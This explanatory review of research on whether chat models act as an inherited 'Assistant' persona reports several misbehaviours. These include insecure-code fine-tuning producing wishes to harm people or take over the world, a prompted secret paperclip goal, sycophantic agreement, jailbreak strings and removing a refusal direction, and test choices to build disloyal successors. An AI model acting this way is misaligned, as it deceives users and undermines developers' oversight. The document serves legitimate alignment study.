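| Careful and honest | 90% | 0.001 | 6% | 0.8 | 90% |
| Careless | 8% | 0.05 | 27% | 0.8 | 8% |
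| Malicious | 2% | 0.5 | 67% | 0.9 | 2% |

A malicious Assistant would also behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues observed this in language models trained to write insecure code, which went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Other researchers found that the broad change didn't appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The last column shows a possible reason. Nearly any character would write insecure code on request, so the example gives almost no evidence about which character is speaking.

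The same account covers stranger results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The description of Pangolin served as evidence about the character, as a description in a document frame does.

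Chat models also make claims that suit a human speaker. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI disasters. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal. The opening nearly forced the model to supply a secret goal, so the result shows which stereotype it most readily produced and isn't evidence that Claude had such a goal.

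Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that strongly controlled the broad misbehaviour that appeared after narrow training. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case they would be overrepresented among the features researchers find.

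### Bad acting, or something behind the character

Some behaviour fits no plausible character. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its private reasoning had the right answer, but its reply began with "no", followed by an apology and a "yes". Strings of near-gibberish, found by a search program, can make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model playing the character poorly. Similarly, a character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better.

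This is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If human-like behaviour counts in its favour and inhuman behaviour counts as bad acting, not much is left that could count against it. Marks and colleagues concede that it is often difficult to say whether a given behaviour supports their account. They also don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a chat model does, and they set out several views of what else there might be:

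| View | Where goal-directed behaviour comes from | Could it override the Assistant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked "shoggoth" (an alien creature) | The model itself, whose goals may resemble nobody's | Yes |
| Actor | A second persona that plays the Assistant | Yes, if it plays the part unfaithfully |
| Router | Partly a simple mechanism that chooses among personas | Only by switching to another persona |
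| Narrative | Partly the plot of a story in which the Assistant appears | Yes, if the plot turns that way |
| Operating system | The personas alone, which a neutral model runs | No |

The router is the least familiar of these. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to change personas whenever the user seems bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even though none of its personas had that aim.

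One experiment compares a chat model with its base model on this question. In the prompt, a user offers the Assistant two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means answering a question about dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result, so the next word is still part of the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

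So the chat model's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's lines. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired those preferences, while on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have carried over into other text. The experiment can't distinguish between these views, but it is evidence against the idea that the base model already had the Assistant's preferences and applied them everywhere.

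Outside a dialogue, even a chat model usually continues text much as a base model would. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it apparently treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued the file. Marks and colleagues regard this as evidence against the strongest shoggoth views. They are unsure how well their account will hold up as post-training gets longer, since that gives a model more opportunity to develop something that isn't a persona.

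### An Assistant direction in base models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant among a model's other characters. They had three chat models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and again as themselves. For each role r they averaged the network's internal activations over the answers. Subtracting the mean of the roles from the average for the default Assistant gives a direction:

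$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_r$$

Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards the Assistant's end of this axis, and ghosts, bards and hermits lie towards the other. Researchers can move a model's output along the axis by adding a multiple of a to its activations as it writes, which is called steering. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant while it played an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering further often made models mystical and theatrical. They were still recognisable characters, as the persona account predicts, although a hidden agent could presumably play those parts too.

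Lu and colleagues then added the directions from two chat models to the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. A base model has no default speaker to question, so they gave each model openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and sampled 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a religious purpose. Speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

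The same direction therefore already represents something like "helpful professional" before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from human characters of this sort, and that associations such as being an AI come later. But the direction was found in the chat models. The test shows that it has a meaningful effect in base models, but not that it corresponds to a single character there or stands out among thousands of other directions.

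They also had Gemma's base model read the answers the chat version wrote in its various roles. The activations varied in nearly the same main ways in both models. This mostly shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads their answers, which any good predictor of dialogue has to do.

Even after post-training, a model's position on the axis isn't very stable. In simulated conversations about coding, the chat models stayed close to the Assistant's end, but they drifted away when the user was distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted the next answer's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous answer. A chat model still seems to infer from the text who is speaking, but with a strong initial bias towards the Assistant.

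### Agreement with a stated answer

Chat models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens, using multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option.

They examined attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from one place in the text to another. For each head, they took its output from the run without the opinion and copied it into the run with the opinion. They then measured how far the model moved back towards the right answer:

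$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Here Δ is the log-odds of the right option against the user's option. Suppose Δ is 4 without the user's opinion in the prompt, −2 with it, and −1.3 after copying one head's output. That head scores 0.7/6, or about 0.12. A score of 1 would mean that Δ had returned to 4.

Some attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and others in later layers retrieved the answer. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. For the ten strongest late heads, the averages were 0.118 and 0.117. Post-training apparently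 more than doubled the influence of a stated opinion without changing how the model retrieved answers.

The base model had no user to flatter, however, so Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is" with a plain statement that the answer is, for example, B, then repeated the statement without the letter. In a worksheet or textbook, the two statements would normally match. The base model's heads may therefore support ordinary consistency between sentences, which a model can learn from human text. The chat model was given the same wording in its usual chat format, so the format may explain part of the difference between the models.

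### Refusals before safety training

Base language models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat versions 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

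The prompts put the request after a label for the user and ended with a label for the assistant. The result therefore shows what a base model predicts an assistant would say, and labelling the speaker differently might well change the reply. A commenter suggests that a "henchman" would have fewer scruples, which would be easy to test by changing one word in the prompt.

Kissane and colleagues also found a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Adding it to the base models raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, even when the direction came from the chat version. In these two families, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

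The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Its web data predates November 2022, so it can't have contained ChatGPT's refusals. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralising explanations. Steering it often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the speaker claims not to understand or to be unable to help. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing.

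A commenter reports a similar test of Pythia 12B, whose training data also predates ChatGPT. With bare labels, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. With an added sentence about an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused all of them, even though the sentence didn't mention refusing. Many of these refusals were again of the incompetent kind. The test counts refusals by their opening phrases, so it treats an apology for not understanding the same as an objection on principle.

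### Human writing or earlier chatbots?

Since ChatGPT's release, users have posted a great deal of its output on the web, and later models are trained on it. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes this feedback loop. If a model produces a good explanation of a formula, people learn it from the chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which the next model is trained on. A standard apology can spread in the same way.

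Developers also add such material on purpose. Commenters on the refusal study point out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered out "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Outsiders don't know whether the same was true of Qwen 1.5, but Kissane and colleagues noticed that its base model had no trouble with Qwen's own chat format, which a model trained only on ordinary web pages would be unlikely to have learned. When a base model like this answers as an assistant, it may be imitating earlier models from the same developer.

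OpenAI's davinci-002 allows a cleaner comparison. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which has no radioactive contamination. They can't rule out that newer base models such as Llama were trained on the output of other language models. They gave various models the first 500 words of human texts to continue. The chat models tended to treat the text as a task and would summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to instruct them to continue. The base models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, continued the text without being told to. So whatever chatbot text Llama had been trained on, it didn't write as the Assistant by default. Because davinci-002 is almost certainly no longer available, clean comparisons now have to use older open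 models such as LLaMA 1 and Pythia.

On this evidence, human text alone could account for the helpful professionals on the Assistant axis, for agreement with an answer stated earlier, and for blunt or apologetic refusals. People in service jobs turn down requests, and customers and forum members often say they can't help. But one commenter searched Pythia's training text for refusals like the ones it gave and found none, so the model may have combined several kinds of writing. The polished refusals of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, and Qwen's ease with a chat format, more probably come from chatbot output or instruction data. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain some of the difference between it and these two.

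Claude's paperclips come from what people have written about AI, and belong to neither group. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much such writing matters. They trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

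The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which went against its developers' intentions. In one question, it is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the official goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second:

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, new situations |
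| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the first and third models didn't clearly predict either good or bad behaviour from an AI assistant. The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they didn't describe. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

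The experiment bears on a disagreement about nostalgebraist's essay *the void*. One commenter accepted nearly all of it but doubted that writing about future AI dangers has a substantial effect on models. The added stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, and only in situations they covered. After identical post-training, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Yet removing the ordinary discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 to 18 points, which is hard to explain if such discussion has no influence. The filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether warnings, fiction or chatbot transcripts were responsible.

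The effect of the good examples lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. These are answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently when it has real tools to use. The filtered model's training data contained very little about AI, yet when its prompt said it was an AI assistant, it chose the better action more often than the model trained on ordinary data. It may have relied on what people usually write about helpful humans.
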